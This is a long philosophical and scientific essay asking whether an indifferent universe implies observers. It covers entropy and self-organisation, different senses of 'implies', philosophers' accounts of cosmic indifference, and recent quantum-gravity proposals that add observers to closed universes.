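# Does an indifferent universe imply an observer? Entropy, life, intelligence and purpose

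## What is the argument from an indifferent universe to an observer?

A universe is indifferent if its basic laws take no account of what is good or bad for anyone. The argument is that in such a universe, entropy rises, ordered structures form spontaneously and life evolves, until the universe contains beings that can observe it. Some people conclude only that the universe was bound, or at least likely, to produce observers. Others conclude that observers are the universe's purpose.

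The argument is attractive largely because it is meant to derive a purpose from a picture of the world in which nobody intends anything, whereas older arguments for a purpose in nature usually start from a creator's purpose. If it works, a person who rejects design in nature must still accept that nature has a purpose.

### The argument in seven steps

With each link in the form that its defenders could best support, the argument runs as follows.

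1. The universe has no aims. Nobody made it for the sake of a result.
2. The entropy of the universe rises. Energy that starts out concentrated spreads out and becomes less available for work.
3. Rising entropy drives self-organisation. Energy on its way to being spread out flows through matter, and matter in such a flow settles into structures that spread the energy faster.
4. Self-organisation yields life. Somewhere, given enough time, some of these structures come to maintain and copy themselves.
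5. Evolution yields intelligence. Imperfect copying brings natural selection, and sooner or later organisms that can model their surroundings leave more descendants than their rivals.
6. So observers follow from the universe's own laws.
7. So observers are what the universe is for.

The link between entropy and self-organisation is the surprising one, because people usually think that rising entropy destroys order. Defenders reply that ordered structures are good at turning usable energy into heat, a process called dissipation, which raises the entropy of the surroundings. On this view, the second law of thermodynamics helps to produce order. In the best-known attempt to make the idea precise, the physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter driven by an outside energy source tends toward arrangements that formed by absorbing and dissipating unusually large amounts of energy. He called this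 dissipative adaptation.

The opening and the conclusion seem to contradict each other, because a universe without aims turns out to be for something. On a charitable reading, the opening denies an intention, while the conclusion asserts an end that nobody set. Even then, the conclusion needs a premise that the list and most versions of the argument leave out, roughly that a universe is for whatever its laws reliably bring about.

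### What the terms mean

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one sees at large scale. OpenStax's *Statistical Interpretation of Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a textbook chapter, explains it with coins. Counting each coin separately, five coins can land in 32 ways. One of these gives five heads, while ten give three heads and two tails. Each coin-by-coin result is a microstate, and the total number of heads is the macrostate. Three heads has higher entropy than five heads because more microstates fit it.

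With more coins the imbalance becomes enormous. A hundred coins have about 1.27 × 10³⁰ microstates, of which one is all heads and about 10²⁹ are half heads and half tails. Someone who tossed all hundred once a second would wait about 2 × 10²² years to see all heads or all tails, a trillion times the age of the universe. In 96% of the tosses, between 40 and 60 coins would land heads.

Gas in a box behaves much like the coins, with "left half" and "right half" in place of heads and tails. Lebowitz (2007), in *From Time-symmetric Microscopic Dynamics to Time-asymmetric Macroscopic Behavior*, considers N particles that a partition confines to the left half. Removing the partition multiplies the number of available microstates by roughly 2ᴺ. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy is S = k log W, where W is the number of microstates and k is a constant of nature, so the entropy rises by Nk log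 2. For a mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ particles, the rise is about 5.8 joules per kelvin. This figure looks small only because the formula takes a logarithm. Lebowitz notes that the factor of 2ᴺ is far larger than the ratio of the volume of the known universe to that of a proton.

*Entropy and Frenesy* (Maes, 2026) explains that a glass of water is more likely to be mixed than to have all its fast molecules on the left because there are overwhelmingly more ways to be mixed. Nature does not have to "prefer disorder" for this to happen. The paper also warns against equating entropy with messiness, although textbooks, including OpenStax, often use "disorder" as shorthand.

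The second law is that the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. In principle, it can fall for a while if the gas starts in certain exact arrangements, such as one in which every particle happens to be moving away from the partition when the partition is removed. Lebowitz points out that the share of such arrangements shrinks exponentially as the number of atoms grows, and is negligible for anything large enough to see.

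An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, while an open system exchanges both. Physicists commonly treat the universe as a whole as isolated, but a planet, a cell or a person is not. *Beyond fatalism* (Merlo and Barandiaran, 2024) describes an organism as taking in energy and matter, producing order within itself and exporting waste and entropy. Its own entropy can fall as long as the entropy outside rises by at least as much.

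Whether entropy rises or falls therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The astrophysicist Elbaz (2026), in *Global statistical entropy and its implications for the main sequences of stars*, notes that a shining star is an open system, but that one can treat the star and its escaping light together as an isolated one. Elbaz estimates that fusion in the Sun lowers the entropy of its matter by about 1.6 × 10³⁹ k every second, while the sunlight adds about 3.6 × 10⁴⁵ k, about two million times as much.

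Self-organisation is the appearance of large-scale order from local interactions, with no external plan. For example, oil in a pan over a low flame can form a regular pattern of cells in which the oil rises and sinks, though no molecule encodes the pattern.

An observer is a system that registers and records its surroundings. A seismograph with its roll of paper meets this definition, and so, arguably, does a bacterium that compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago. Observers in this sense appear long before intelligence, so the link from evolution to intelligence matters only if observers must be conscious or able to think about the universe as a whole. Most people who defend the last step do want observers of that kind. Recording is also tied to entropy. Maes remarks that in a universe where entropy ran the other way, observers would have memory records of what we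 call the future.

### Who has argued this way

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization*, set out a version of this argument as a chain of "theorems". The theorems are that life is the "specific higher aim" of evolution, that reflective thought is a higher form of life, and that human society carries reflection further. For Christians, he added that the Church is the axis of this movement. He conceded that none of the propositions, taken separately, is "rigidly deductive".

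Schneider and Sagan gave the argument its thermodynamic form in *Into the Cool*. They hold that complex organisation, living and nonliving, assists nature's tendency to reduce gradients, which are differences in temperature, pressure or chemistry across which energy can flow. Project Syndicate's *Science and the Meaning of Life* summarises the thesis as the claim that the second law causes life and drives evolution toward complexity for the "sole purpose" of spreading energy out. In this version, dissipation is the end and observers are at most an effective means to it, so anyone who uses it for the seventh step has to replace dissipation with another end.

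Elbaz makes a more cautious, astrophysical version of the argument. Organised matter such as stars and galaxies produces entropy efficiently by turning energy into large numbers of low-energy photons. Per kilogram, a human body produces entropy about 200,000 times faster than the Sun. Elbaz infers that life may be a "highly probable outcome" of the evolution of matter, but stresses that this reasoning does not show that life exists elsewhere. Elbaz draws no conclusion about purpose.

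*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a text from the effective accelerationism movement, also presents a technological version of the argument. It runs from dissipation through life, evolution and intelligence to consciousness, and ends with a call to follow the "will of the universe".

One can accept much of the argument and still reject its conclusion. *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015) treats life as a natural consequence of growing order in an expanding universe, but finds no purpose, plan or design in the evidence.

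### Four meanings of "implies"

The claim that an indifferent universe implies observers can mean at least four things, which we can distinguish with an example about coins. Suppose someone tosses a hundred coins above a table.

If exactly fifty of a hundred tossed coins land heads, then they did not all land tails. The first statement logically entails the second, because asserting one and denying the other would be a contradiction. The coins' fall is physically inevitable but not logically guaranteed, because a hovering coin involves no contradiction, although the law of gravity rules it out in the circumstances. The number of heads will very probably be between 40 and 60, but a hundred heads is possible.

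Now suppose a bystander calls out "heads wins". The remark makes sense only if somebody has a stake in the toss. This is presupposition, which works quite differently from the others. The description "heads wins" requires a gambler, but the toss did not produce one or make one likely, and the coins would have landed the same way if nobody had bet.

Applied to observers, the four meanings give four separate theses, each of which would fail for a different reason.

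| "Implies" as | The thesis about observers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical entailment | A universe with these laws and no observers is a contradiction | One consistent description of such a universe |
| Physical inevitability | The laws and starting conditions permit no history without observers | One permitted history that contains none |
| High probability | Observers appear in most of the permitted histories, weighted by probability | A sound calculation on which they rarely appear |
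| Presupposition | Calling the universe indifferent, or describing it at all, already requires someone to do so | A description that makes sense with nobody to give it |

Defenders of the argument hold different theses, and their wording does not always make clear which. Elbaz makes a claim about probability. *On the Arrow of Time and Organized Complexity in the Universe* (2023) proposes a law under which organised complexity may fall temporarily but "will inevitably increase" later. This is a claim of physical inevitability, but about complexity, not yet about observers. Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder* (2017) describes a research programme in which agency, purpose and meaning are "inevitable corollaries of physical laws". In the context of physics, this more naturally means physical inevitability, although a corollary is strictly something that follows by logic.

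Popular versions tend to conflate the meanings. On The Philosophy Forum, the user ucarr argues that in an eternal, mechanistic universe "probability makes it inevitable life will appear". Ucarr adds that all life has intentions, so intentions and teleology (explanation of something by the end it serves) are essential features of any such universe. The argument moves from probability to inevitability, and then to what is essential to the universe.

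The second law falls between two of the meanings. It is probabilistic, because lower-entropy arrangements exist, but the odds against reaching them are so extreme that physicists treat a rise in entropy as inevitable for practical purposes. That certainty comes from counting microstates. It doesn't extend to the emergence of observers, because nobody has made a comparable count of the histories that lead from a cooling planet to an observer.

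### Necessary and sufficient conditions

An implication has a direction as well as a strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human beings, because there would be no human life without them. A sufficient condition is one that guarantees the result. If an energy gradient is necessary for observers, then observers imply a gradient. The argument depends on the reverse claim, that a gradient is sufficient for observers and so implies them.

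The Moon shows that an energy gradient does not guarantee observers. Sunlight falls on it about as strongly as on the Earth, and it too radiates the energy back to cold space as heat, but no observers have arisen there.

The claim that life needs gradients is easily confused with the claim that gradients are enough to produce life, because the same phrases can express both. Lineweaver and Egan (2008) write in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics* that life requires free energy (energy available to do work), which makes free energy a necessary condition. In a later paper, *Darwinian Evolution as a Product of the Second Law*, Lineweaver argues that life forms came into existence because of gradients in the universe. "Because of" could mean that life could not have arisen without gradients, or that gradients were enough to produce it. Schneider and Sagan openly move from the first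 claim to the second. According to Physics Today's review of their book *Into the Cool*, the final chapter suggests that tapping gradients is more than a necessary condition for life and ultimately explains its purposeful behaviour.

A careful defender will claim that the laws, the low-entropy early state, suitable chemistry, a stable planet and a great deal of time are together enough to produce observers, not that a gradient is enough by itself. Adding conditions does not settle the matter, because several necessary conditions can hold together without being sufficient, a case that Swartz (1997) treats separately in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*. The defender has to specify the conditions and say whether together they guarantee observers or only make them likely.

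## What does it mean to call the universe indifferent?

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the sceptic Philo asks what sort of cause could have produced a world so full of misery. He considers four possibilities: the first causes of the universe are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious, or neither. A mixture of happiness and misery cannot prove pure goodness or pure malice, and a struggle between good and evil powers would not produce such uniform laws. Philo therefore thinks it most probable that the source of all things has "no more regard to good above ill than to heat above cold". Paul Draper's "hypothesis of indifference" is a similar modern view.

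Later writers said much the same of matter, nature or the universe. Russell (1903), in *A Free Man's Worship*, called matter "blind to good and evil". Sagan (1980), in *Cosmos*, wrote that the universe seems "neither benign nor hostile, merely indifferent". Dawkins (1995), in *God's Utility Function*, described digger wasps that paralyse their prey without killing it, so that their larvae have fresh meat. He called nature "pitilessly indifferent" rather than cruel. He argued that a gene that tranquillised gazelles just before the killing bite would spread only if it improved its own chances of being passed on, and he found it hard to see why it would.

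It is not obvious what these statements deny. In *Is the Universe Indifferent?*, the philosopher Guy Kahane observes that cosmologists do not list indifference among the universe's properties. To call the universe indifferent is to say that it lacks something. Kahane tries to identify what is missing by asking what a universe that was not indifferent would be like.

### God, care and value

One answer is that a universe that was not indifferent would contain God. Kahane accepts that if God existed, the universe would not be indifferent, but doubts that people who complain of its indifference are complaining about God's absence itself. They miss something that God would have brought about, and there may be other ways of getting it. Karma, for instance, can be understood as an impersonal principle that brings the world into line with value. People can also feel that something is wrong with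 the world when they see an infant with cancer, without thinking about God.

The literal opposite of indifference is concern, so a universe that was not indifferent would perhaps care about us. But a universe seems to be the wrong kind of thing to care, just as a rock or the number five is. It also lacks many other traits, such as being sleepy or left-handed, and nobody complains about those. Kahane replies that some absences matter more to us than others, so it is not arbitrary to single out this one. But care alone would not satisfy the people who complain. Suppose that a kind alien civilisation watched everything on Earth, grieved over our pains and did nothing. There would be more care in the galaxy, but the universe would seem as indifferent as before. Even if theism were true, God would care about us, but the galaxies and the laws of nature would care no more than they do now.

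Kahane concludes that the complaint about an indifferent universe is mainly about a mismatch between value and the way the world works. In a universe that was not indifferent, causes would tend to prevent pointless suffering, whereas in ours people need luck to avoid it. If a child survived one danger after another by coincidence, we would be relieved but would still wish the child had been safe all along.

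This reading has two advantages over the others. It explains why people think they can observe the universe's indifference even though they can't see whether it has feelings. They can see that disease strikes people who have done nothing to deserve it. It also explains why adding minds to the world need not make it less indifferent, since the Greek gods had minds and purposes and were still often indifferent to human suffering.

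Kahane also separates indifference from insignificance, which many writers treat as the same thing. If human beings were too insignificant to matter, a caring universe would be right to ignore them. Someone who protests that the universe ignores the suffering of innocent people assumes that those people matter.

### How blind causes can favour the good

A world can match value for different reasons. In what Kahane calls grounded correspondence, good things happen because they are good, as they would if a benevolent God arranged them. In de facto correspondence, a world turns out well by luck alone. If there are enough universes, some are probably utopias by chance. Dispositional correspondence lies between these two. Causes make certain outcomes likely, and those outcomes happen to be good, but their goodness doesn't help explain why they occur.

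Kahane's example of dispositional correspondence is natural selection. Value plays no part in how selection works, yet over time it has produced more complex forms of life, then consciousness and pleasure, and later the abilities that make knowledge, morality and love possible. Many people think these things are good in themselves, but a biologist can explain how they arose without mentioning that they are good.

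Kahane adds that we do not know how robust this tendency is. Life on Earth may have been an improbable accident, and life may not reliably lead to consciousness. The same process also brings predation, disease and starvation. Even a universe with far more good than bad could seem chillingly indifferent, because people chiefly object to horrific, undeserved suffering that nothing made up for.

The distinction removes one apparent contradiction from the argument about observers. If indifference is a matter of the basic laws, calling a universe indifferent rules out a grounded correspondence between those laws and value, but not a dispositional one. Such a universe could reliably produce observers, and that could be good. But their reliable appearance would not by itself show that they appear *because* their appearance is good, and anyone who claims that observers are the universe's purpose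 needs to show something closer to that.

### Should we wish the universe were different?

Kahane argues that people who wish for a universe that is not indifferent can imagine one in two ways, neither of which gives them what they want.

The first is to keep history as it was, including slavery, the Holocaust and the plague, and to add a hidden purpose that justifies it all. No suffering would then be pointless. But many people reject the existence of God because they think nothing could justify such horrors. To imagine that something does, they have to imagine that morality is very different from what they believe. Kahane compares this to imagining a world in which Nazi ideology is correct. By Nazi standards, that world would be better than ours, but it would be "morally insane" to regret that we don't live in it.

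The alternative is to keep our moral values and remove the horrors. Kahane argues that in such a world Hitler and Stalin would never have existed, though people tend to picture God stopping them. Their existence depended on a long history of earlier evils, as did that of their victims and of everyone alive today. If a storm had prevented a single Neolithic massacre, different people would have met and had children, and after enough generations almost nobody now alive would have been born. A world without the cruelties of natural selection would probably contain no humans. So a world without the horrors would be better than ours, but not for the people whose suffering made us wish for it.

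One could suppose that history runs as it did until we arrive, and that miracles then begin. Kahane finds this even more arbitrary than the actual world, because the universe would allow millennia of suffering and then start protecting certain people who had done nothing to earn it.

The dilemma is weaker against someone who wants there to be less suffering, whoever exists. Kahane grants that this is an impersonal reason to prefer the better world, and that that world would have been better for people whose lives were not worth living, but thinks we should focus on more realistic alternatives for them, such as an earlier end to slavery. The dilemma still shows that the wish cannot be fulfilled for the sake of most of the victims who inspired it.

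Kahane ends by calling the world's indifference "a condition for our very existence". This makes indifference necessary only for the people who actually exist, and not sufficient for them or anyone else, so it doesn't show that an indifferent universe implies observers.

### Trisel on indifference and meaning

Trisel (2019), in *Why the Indifference of the Universe Is Irrelevant to Life's Meaning*, treats indifference as the absence of two attitudes, concern for us and preferences about what we should do. Someone might object that the universe does care, because we are part of it and we care. Trisel replies that pessimists mean the rest of the universe, and concedes that the rest is indifferent.

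Trisel thinks the universe's indifference should not upset us. Suppose Mary is angry with Joan for ignoring her, and then learns that Joan is in a coma. Mary's anger is misplaced, because Joan cannot respond. Likewise, the universe is incapable of caring. We are not troubled that our houses don't care about us, and Trisel sees no reason to feel differently about the universe.

Trisel argues that even a caring universe would probably not make our lives more meaningful. If it sympathised with the victims of a hurricane but could not help them, people could easily forget its sympathy, much as they forget for long stretches that they will die. Nor would its sympathy give anyone guidance about what to do.

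Trisel adapts a dilemma from Plato's *Euthyphro* to question whether a universe with preferences would be more useful as a moral guide than an indifferent one. If an action is right only because the universe prefers it, then torturing a child would be right if the universe happened to prefer that. If the universe prefers the action because it is right, then the action is right regardless of what the universe prefers. Such a universe might still know more about morality than we do, but we would need a way to check that its advice was trustworthy.

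People find meaning in knowledge, relationships and achievements, and the universe's regular laws allow them to plan for these things. Trisel's case relies on the view that such goods are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, and readers who reject that view have less reason to accept the conclusion. The thought experiment also does little to answer Kahane's complaint, because it concerns a universe that cares but cannot help, and Kahane says people are not asking for that. A universe whose laws tended to prevent suffering would improve many lives, whether or not it made them more meaningful.

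Trisel also distinguishes having a purpose for us from caring about us. The universe could have created human beings as entertainment without caring about them. So even a proof that observers are the universe's purpose would not show that the universe cares about them.

### Does the word "indifferent" imply a mind?

Some people might hope to reach an observer more quickly, from the meaning of the word. The argument would go like this:

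1. Indifference is a relation: someone is indifferent to something.
2. Only a being with a mind can be indifferent.
3. The universe is indifferent.
4. So there is a mind.

As it stands, this argument would imply that the universe itself has a mind. A variant replaces the second premise with the claim that there must be someone to be indifferent *to*, and concludes that the universe contains somebody to whom it is indifferent.

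The philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer gives the first premise some support in *The Nature and Ethics of Indifference*. He describes a state of indifference as involving a subject, an object, an attitude or orientation that the subject lacks, and a set of circumstances. The subject must be capable of having an attitude or orientation. For Lillehammer, institutions and perhaps whole social systems can be subjects as well as individual people, because they can have purposes, but a rock normally cannot.

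If only such subjects can be indifferent, however, neither Sagan nor Dawkins has given us reason to believe the third premise. "The universe is indifferent" can mean that the universe has an attitude of indifference, or simply that it does not care. A rock is not awake, but it doesn't follow that the rock is asleep. Kahane likewise says that the universe neither cares about us nor regards us with callous indifference. The argument uses both meanings, because the third premise is plausible only if it means that the universe does not care, while the conclusion follows only if the premise describes an attitude.

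The way people write about nature encourages readers to mistake indifference for an attitude. Dawkins calls things "callous", a word for people who ought to care and don't, but he also explains that genes don't care about suffering because they don't care about anything. Cosmologists use "indifference" without implying an attitude or a mind. *Multiverses and Cosmology* reports that the philosopher McMullin used "indifference principles" for the approach of starting from very generic initial conditions and letting the laws of physics determine what follows.

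Lillehammer also offers a looser sense of indifference, in which one thing makes no difference to another. In this sense, a person is indifferent to animal suffering if they would think, feel and act the same whether or not the animals suffered. Lillehammer allows parallel descriptions for subjects that are not persons. If we stretch the idea to a falling boulder, we can say that it is indifferent to the hiker below because it would fall just as fast if the path were empty. This describes how boulders fall and doesn't require the boulder to have a mind.

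The object of indifference need not be able to observe anything, or even exist. Lillehammer counts events, facts and mere possibilities as possible objects, with examples ranging from future Tuesdays to the mood swings of Sherlock Holmes. A universe could therefore be indifferent to whether life ever appears in it, so the argument that an indifferent universe needs someone to be indifferent to also fails.

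### A lifeless universe

We can imagine a universe with the same basic laws as ours, but with only a few stars and bare planets, on which no life ever arises. Nothing in it would be good or bad for anyone, but it could still be indifferent, because the claim that its laws take no account of anyone's good is partly a claim about what would happen if somebody were there. If an animal had been under a falling boulder, its pain would have made no difference to the boulder's path. That can be true even if there are never any animals. So an indifferent universe without observers is apparently not contradictory, and the word "indifferent" does not logically entail that anyone exists.

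A defender may object that *we* have just described this universe, so it has an observer. The objection confuses what is true of a world with what someone in that world can state. A person on the street can truly say "there is nobody in the house", but the statement becomes false if they go inside to say it. Likewise, we can describe a lifeless universe without being in it.

Philosophers distinguish truth *at* a world from truth *in* a world. *Inner and Outer Truth* credits Robert Adams and Kit Fine with introducing the distinction independently. A proposition, which is roughly what a sentence states, is true at a world if it represents that world correctly. To be true in the world, it must also exist there. If propositions cannot exist without minds or language, then "this universe is indifferent" is true at a lifeless universe but not in it. If propositions exist whether or not anyone thinks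 of them, it can be true in the lifeless universe as well. Neither view implies that the universe contains an observer.

*Two distinctions about world-relative truth* (2025) argues that this distinction can be made precise in two radically different ways, and that the choice between them matters for theories of properties and propositions. The reply to the defender needs only the basic idea that a description can fit a world in which nobody gives it. In an exchange with fdrake on The Philosophy Forum, Michael applies that idea to gold. Perhaps nothing is true *in* a world without language, but it doesn't follow that gold cannot exist there. Some physicists think a universe needs an observer for other reasons, which come from physics and do not depend on what "indifferent" means.

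On Kahane's reading, a universe is less indifferent the more its causes tend toward things of value. A universe that reliably produced conscious beings capable of love and knowledge would then be, in that respect, less indifferent than one that stayed lifeless. Observers would count, if anything, against a universe's indifference, which makes the lifeless universe an even harder case for anyone who argues that indifference implies an observer.

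Complaining about an indifferent universe does require an observer. In a lifeless universe, nobody resents the laws or hopes for better ones. Pointless suffering also requires somebody to suffer, but we know suffering exists because we observe it, and we could not have inferred it from the blindness of the laws. Russell found it strange that blind nature had produced beings able to judge its works. If they had never existed, nobody would have judged nature, but it would have been just as blind.

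## Does a universe need an observer in order to exist?

If no universe could exist without an observer, every universe would contain observers at some point in its history, however "indifferent" is defined. Nobody would have to show that rising entropy leads to life or that evolution leads to intelligence. The American physicist John Wheeler came close to this view with his participatory anthropic principle, which holds that observers help to bring the universe into being. This goes further than the strong anthropic principle, which holds that the universe must allow observers to exist at some stage.

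### Wheeler's participatory universe

Wheeler began from an experiment with light he described in 1978. A half-silvered mirror gives a single photon two possible routes. Ordinary mirrors then make the routes cross, and there is a detector at the end of each. If nothing is at the crossing, each photon sets off one detector or the other at random, and it seems natural to say it took the route leading there. If the experimenter puts a second half-silvered mirror at the crossing, the routes interfere, and with suitable path lengths every photon reaches the same detector. Blocking either route destroys the interference, so now it seems natural to say the photon took both.

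The experimenter can delay the choice until the photon has passed the first mirror. By then the photon should already have taken one route or both, but the result still depends on whether the second mirror is there at the end. Wheeler also imagined an astronomical version using light from a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy. The gravity of a nearer galaxy bends the light around both sides of that nearer galaxy, and an astronomer can choose today how to measure light that set out billions of years ago.

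Wheeler concluded that the photon has no definite route until something registers it. He did not think that the astronomer changes the past, but that we are wrong to picture the past as settled in every detail. He compared this to a game of twenty questions in which the other guests have secretly agreed not to choose a word. Each answers yes or no freely, as long as at least one word still fits all the answers. The player eventually arrives at a word that no one had chosen beforehand, and other questions would have led to a different one.

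By 1989 Wheeler had condensed the idea into the slogan "it from bit". He meant that every "it", whether a particle, a field or spacetime itself, owes its existence to "bits", the answers to yes-or-no questions that measuring devices register. On this view, observers help build the universe that produced them by asking those questions, even though they live long after the Big Bang.

At most, the experiment shows that the photon's route is indefinite until something registers it. The quasar, the galaxy and the light must all exist before the astronomer can choose anything. To extend the result to the existence of the universe, Wheeler needs the extra premise that things are nothing more than registered answers. One can accept the experimental result without that premise. In pilot-wave theory, for example, the particle always takes one definite route, while a wave that guides it takes both.

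Wheeler thought that an irreversible mark, such as a darkened grain in a photographic plate, was enough for registration, and that consciousness had no part in the quantum process. People later communicated the results and gave them meaning.

### Measurement without a mind

Most accounts of quantum theory agree with him about the photographic plate, since they count any interaction that leaves a record as a measurement. The physics blog 4gravitons gives an everyday example in *Bonus Info For "Cosmic Paradox Reveals the Awful Consequence of an Observer-Free Universe"*. If a ball was lying next to a bowl and is later in the bowl, something moved it. The ball is a "witness", a system that preserves a trace of what happened to it.

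*Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe* (Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao, 2025) uses one of the simplest quantum examples. Two systems, each of which can be 0 or 1, interact so that the second flips whenever the first is 1. If the second started at 0, it now holds a record of the first. Anyone who then examines the first system alone will find no interference between its 0 and its 1, even if it began in a superposition of both. Physicists call this loss of interference decoherence. Air and light constantly cause decoherence in everyday objects, much faster than anyone could look at them.

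Decoherence does not by itself explain why we see a single outcome, and interpretations of quantum theory differ on why we do. Witten (2026), in *An Observer in de Sitter Space, and Rereading Everett*, contrasts Niels Bohr, who separated a classical observer from the quantum system, with Hugh Everett, who made the observer part of that system, so that looking at a measuring device entangles the observer with the device. On the usual reading of Everett, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch. Other physicists have proposed that superpositions collapse at random, whether or not anyone is looking.

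A few interpretations of quantum mechanics give observers a larger role. In the 1960s Eugene Wigner suggested that a superposition collapses when a conscious being becomes aware of the result, an idea he later gave up. QBists hold that a quantum state expresses an agent's expectations about their own future experiences, but they don't claim that agents create the world. In relational quantum mechanics, facts hold only relative to an observer, but an atom can be an observer.

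Of these, only Wigner's view, which he later abandoned, gives the mind a physical role. Even on that view, a universe without minds would still exist, in a superposition.

### A universe with only one state

Everett included the observer in the quantum system because he thought general relativity forced physicists to rethink quantum theory, especially for a closed universe, which nobody can measure from outside. Recent calculations have turned this problem into a specific paradox.

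A closed universe has no edge, much like the two-dimensional surface of the Earth, where a plane that keeps flying due east eventually comes back to where it started. Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view* that the data do not rule out that our own universe is closed.

The paradox concerns the universe's Hilbert space, the space of its possible quantum states. The dimension of this space is the number of states that a perfect measurement could tell apart, so superpositions of those states do not count separately. A single bit has two such states, ten bits have 1,024, and a hydrogen atom has infinitely many, because its electron can occupy higher and higher orbits. Several lines of argument imply that a closed universe has exactly one, although one would expect it to have a great many.

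The quickest argument uses the holographic principle, according to which the area of a region's boundary limits the number of quantum degrees of freedom inside it. A closed universe has no boundary, so the area is zero and so is the number of degrees of freedom. Harlow (2026), in *Observers, α-parameters, and the Hartle-Hawking state*, calls this perhaps the simplest argument, but also the least precise.

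Another argument comes from work on black holes. Quanta Magazine's *Cosmic Paradox Reveals the Awful Consequence of an Observer-Free Universe* recounts how Juan Maldacena and three colleagues proposed an "island formula" in 2019 that helped explain how information gets out of a black hole. Maldacena then applied the formula to a closed universe. It implies that nothing outside such a universe can be entangled with it. But anything with two or more states can be entangled with something else, so the closed universe must have only one state.

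Physicists can also test directly whether two states differ by calculating their overlap, which is 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart and 1 if they are the same state. In quantum gravity, this calculation uses a path integral, a sum over all the spacetimes that could connect one state to the other. Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao do this in a toy model with one dimension of space, whose states differ only in the kind of particle they contain. For two different particles, the average overlap is 0, as expected. The average of the *squared* overlap should also be close to 0, but it is about 1. Calculating the square requires two copies of the universe, and the sum includes spacetimes that connect one copy to the other. Because of these spacetimes, states that look entirely different are not really distinct.

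Another calculation, for certain closed universes in string theory, does not use averages. In it, the overlap of any two states is the product of two numbers, one that depends only on the first state and one that depends only on the second. This is possible only if all the states are multiples of a single state.

According to 4gravitons, Wheeler had reached a similar conclusion in the 1960s. In curved spacetime it is hard to say which moment is "now", so he thought a system's state should include every configuration it can evolve into. If a closed universe eventually passes through all its configurations, they all belong to one state.

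A universe with only one state could not store the answer to even one yes-or-no question, such as whether it contains any stars. The physicist Edgar Shaghoulian told Quanta Magazine, "On my desk there are an infinite number of states."

Harlow sees three possible resolutions. We might not live in a closed universe, though it would be surprising if we could learn the shape of the whole universe by noticing that our surroundings are complicated. The arguments might be wrong, but then someone has to find the mistake and explain why correcting it wouldn't also undo the recent progress on black holes. Or the universe might have only one state, and our experience is somehow compatible with that.

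### Putting an observer in

Harlow and colleagues pursued the last option in January 2025. They interpreted the single state as a sign that a closed universe has no *external* observer, and asked what the theory predicts for an observer inside it.

They start with an observer that has e^S states, where S is roughly its number of degrees of freedom. They assume that it behaves classically, like a pointer on a dial, meaning that it has a set of states that survive contact with the environment and is entangled with that environment. The new rule is to copy the pointer's position into an auxiliary system outside the universe before calculating any overlaps. Quantum theory forbids copying an arbitrary unknown state, but it allows copying from a fixed list of alternatives, such as the pointer's positions.

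The copy largely removes the cross-connections, because two copies of the universe can now cross-connect only to the extent that the observer is in the same pointer state in both. Two states picked at random from e^S alternatives match with a probability of about e^(−S), so the squared overlap of two different states of matter falls from about 1 to about e^(−S). With S = 10, that is already less than one in twenty thousand. The observer can treat the universe as having about e^S states, and ordinary quantum mechanics works up to errors of about e^(−S). For a human being, Harlow and colleagues estimate an error of around e^(−10²⁴).

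It sounds odd for a theory's accuracy to depend on who is using it, but its proponents argue that no observer could detect the errors, since an observer with e^S states can't measure or remember anything precisely enough to notice them. The observer's size is also limited, because a heavy enough observer would make a closed universe collapse.

Abdalla and colleagues proposed a different rule in the same month. They keep only spacetimes in which the observer exists continuously from the initial state to the final one, so no cross-connection can involve the observer. The number of states of the universe around the observer then depends on the strength of gravity, not on the size of the observer.

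*The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (McBride, 2026) compares the results in a simple two-dimensional theory of gravity, where a constant S₀ acts as the inverse of gravity's strength. The method of Harlow and colleagues gives the smaller of e^S and e^(2S₀), while the rule of Abdalla and colleagues gives their product. If S were 10 and 2S₀ were 100, the first would count e^10 states and the second e^110. Both counts are far greater than one, but they can't both be correct if they count the same thing.

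### What these papers mean by "observer"

Neither rule mentions life or consciousness. Harlow and colleagues say they would rather avoid discussing in detail what an observer is, and their assumptions are about size, stability and entanglement. A boulder has an enormous number of degrees of freedom and is constantly entangled with the air and light around it, so it seems to qualify. Abdalla and colleagues let the physicist choose which subsystem to treat as the observer, depending on whose experience the physicist wants to calculate. As 4gravitons puts it, neither team could look at a collection of atoms and tell which of them make up an observer.

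The work therefore supports the argument from an indifferent universe much less than headlines about an "observer-free universe" suggest. A closed universe with one state can still exist, but if the calculations are right, it lacks a description in which its contents can differ. The rules supply such a description by starting with an observer, without explaining where the observer came from. Harlow and colleagues write that their theory is for "an observer who has already learned the basic facts about themself". In the terms used for the coins, this is closest to presupposition, because anyone who wants to describe the universe in detail has to pick a subsystem to describe it from.

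The blog's author goes further and says that the observers need not exist. We can ask what someone would have seen in the hot plasma just after the Big Bang, although nobody could have survived there. On this view, the scientific method requires an observer, but the universe existed before there were humans. This is one writer's philosophy, and the author warns that the physicists involved, who were trying to fix a calculation, may not share it.

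### Three proposals from 2026

In February 2026, Harlow extended the 2025 rule to theories in which observers can fluctuate into existence. In such theories, the most likely way for the universe to move from one state to another can be for the first universe to disappear and a new one to form. Harlow argues that the 2025 rule still works there, but that the rule of Abdalla and colleagues sometimes fails because it discards contributions that can be the largest. The paper allows observers to appear by chance but does not discuss chemistry or evolution. Harlow likens the observer proposals to Bohr's division between a classical observer and a quantum system, and concedes that they are "still rather speculative".

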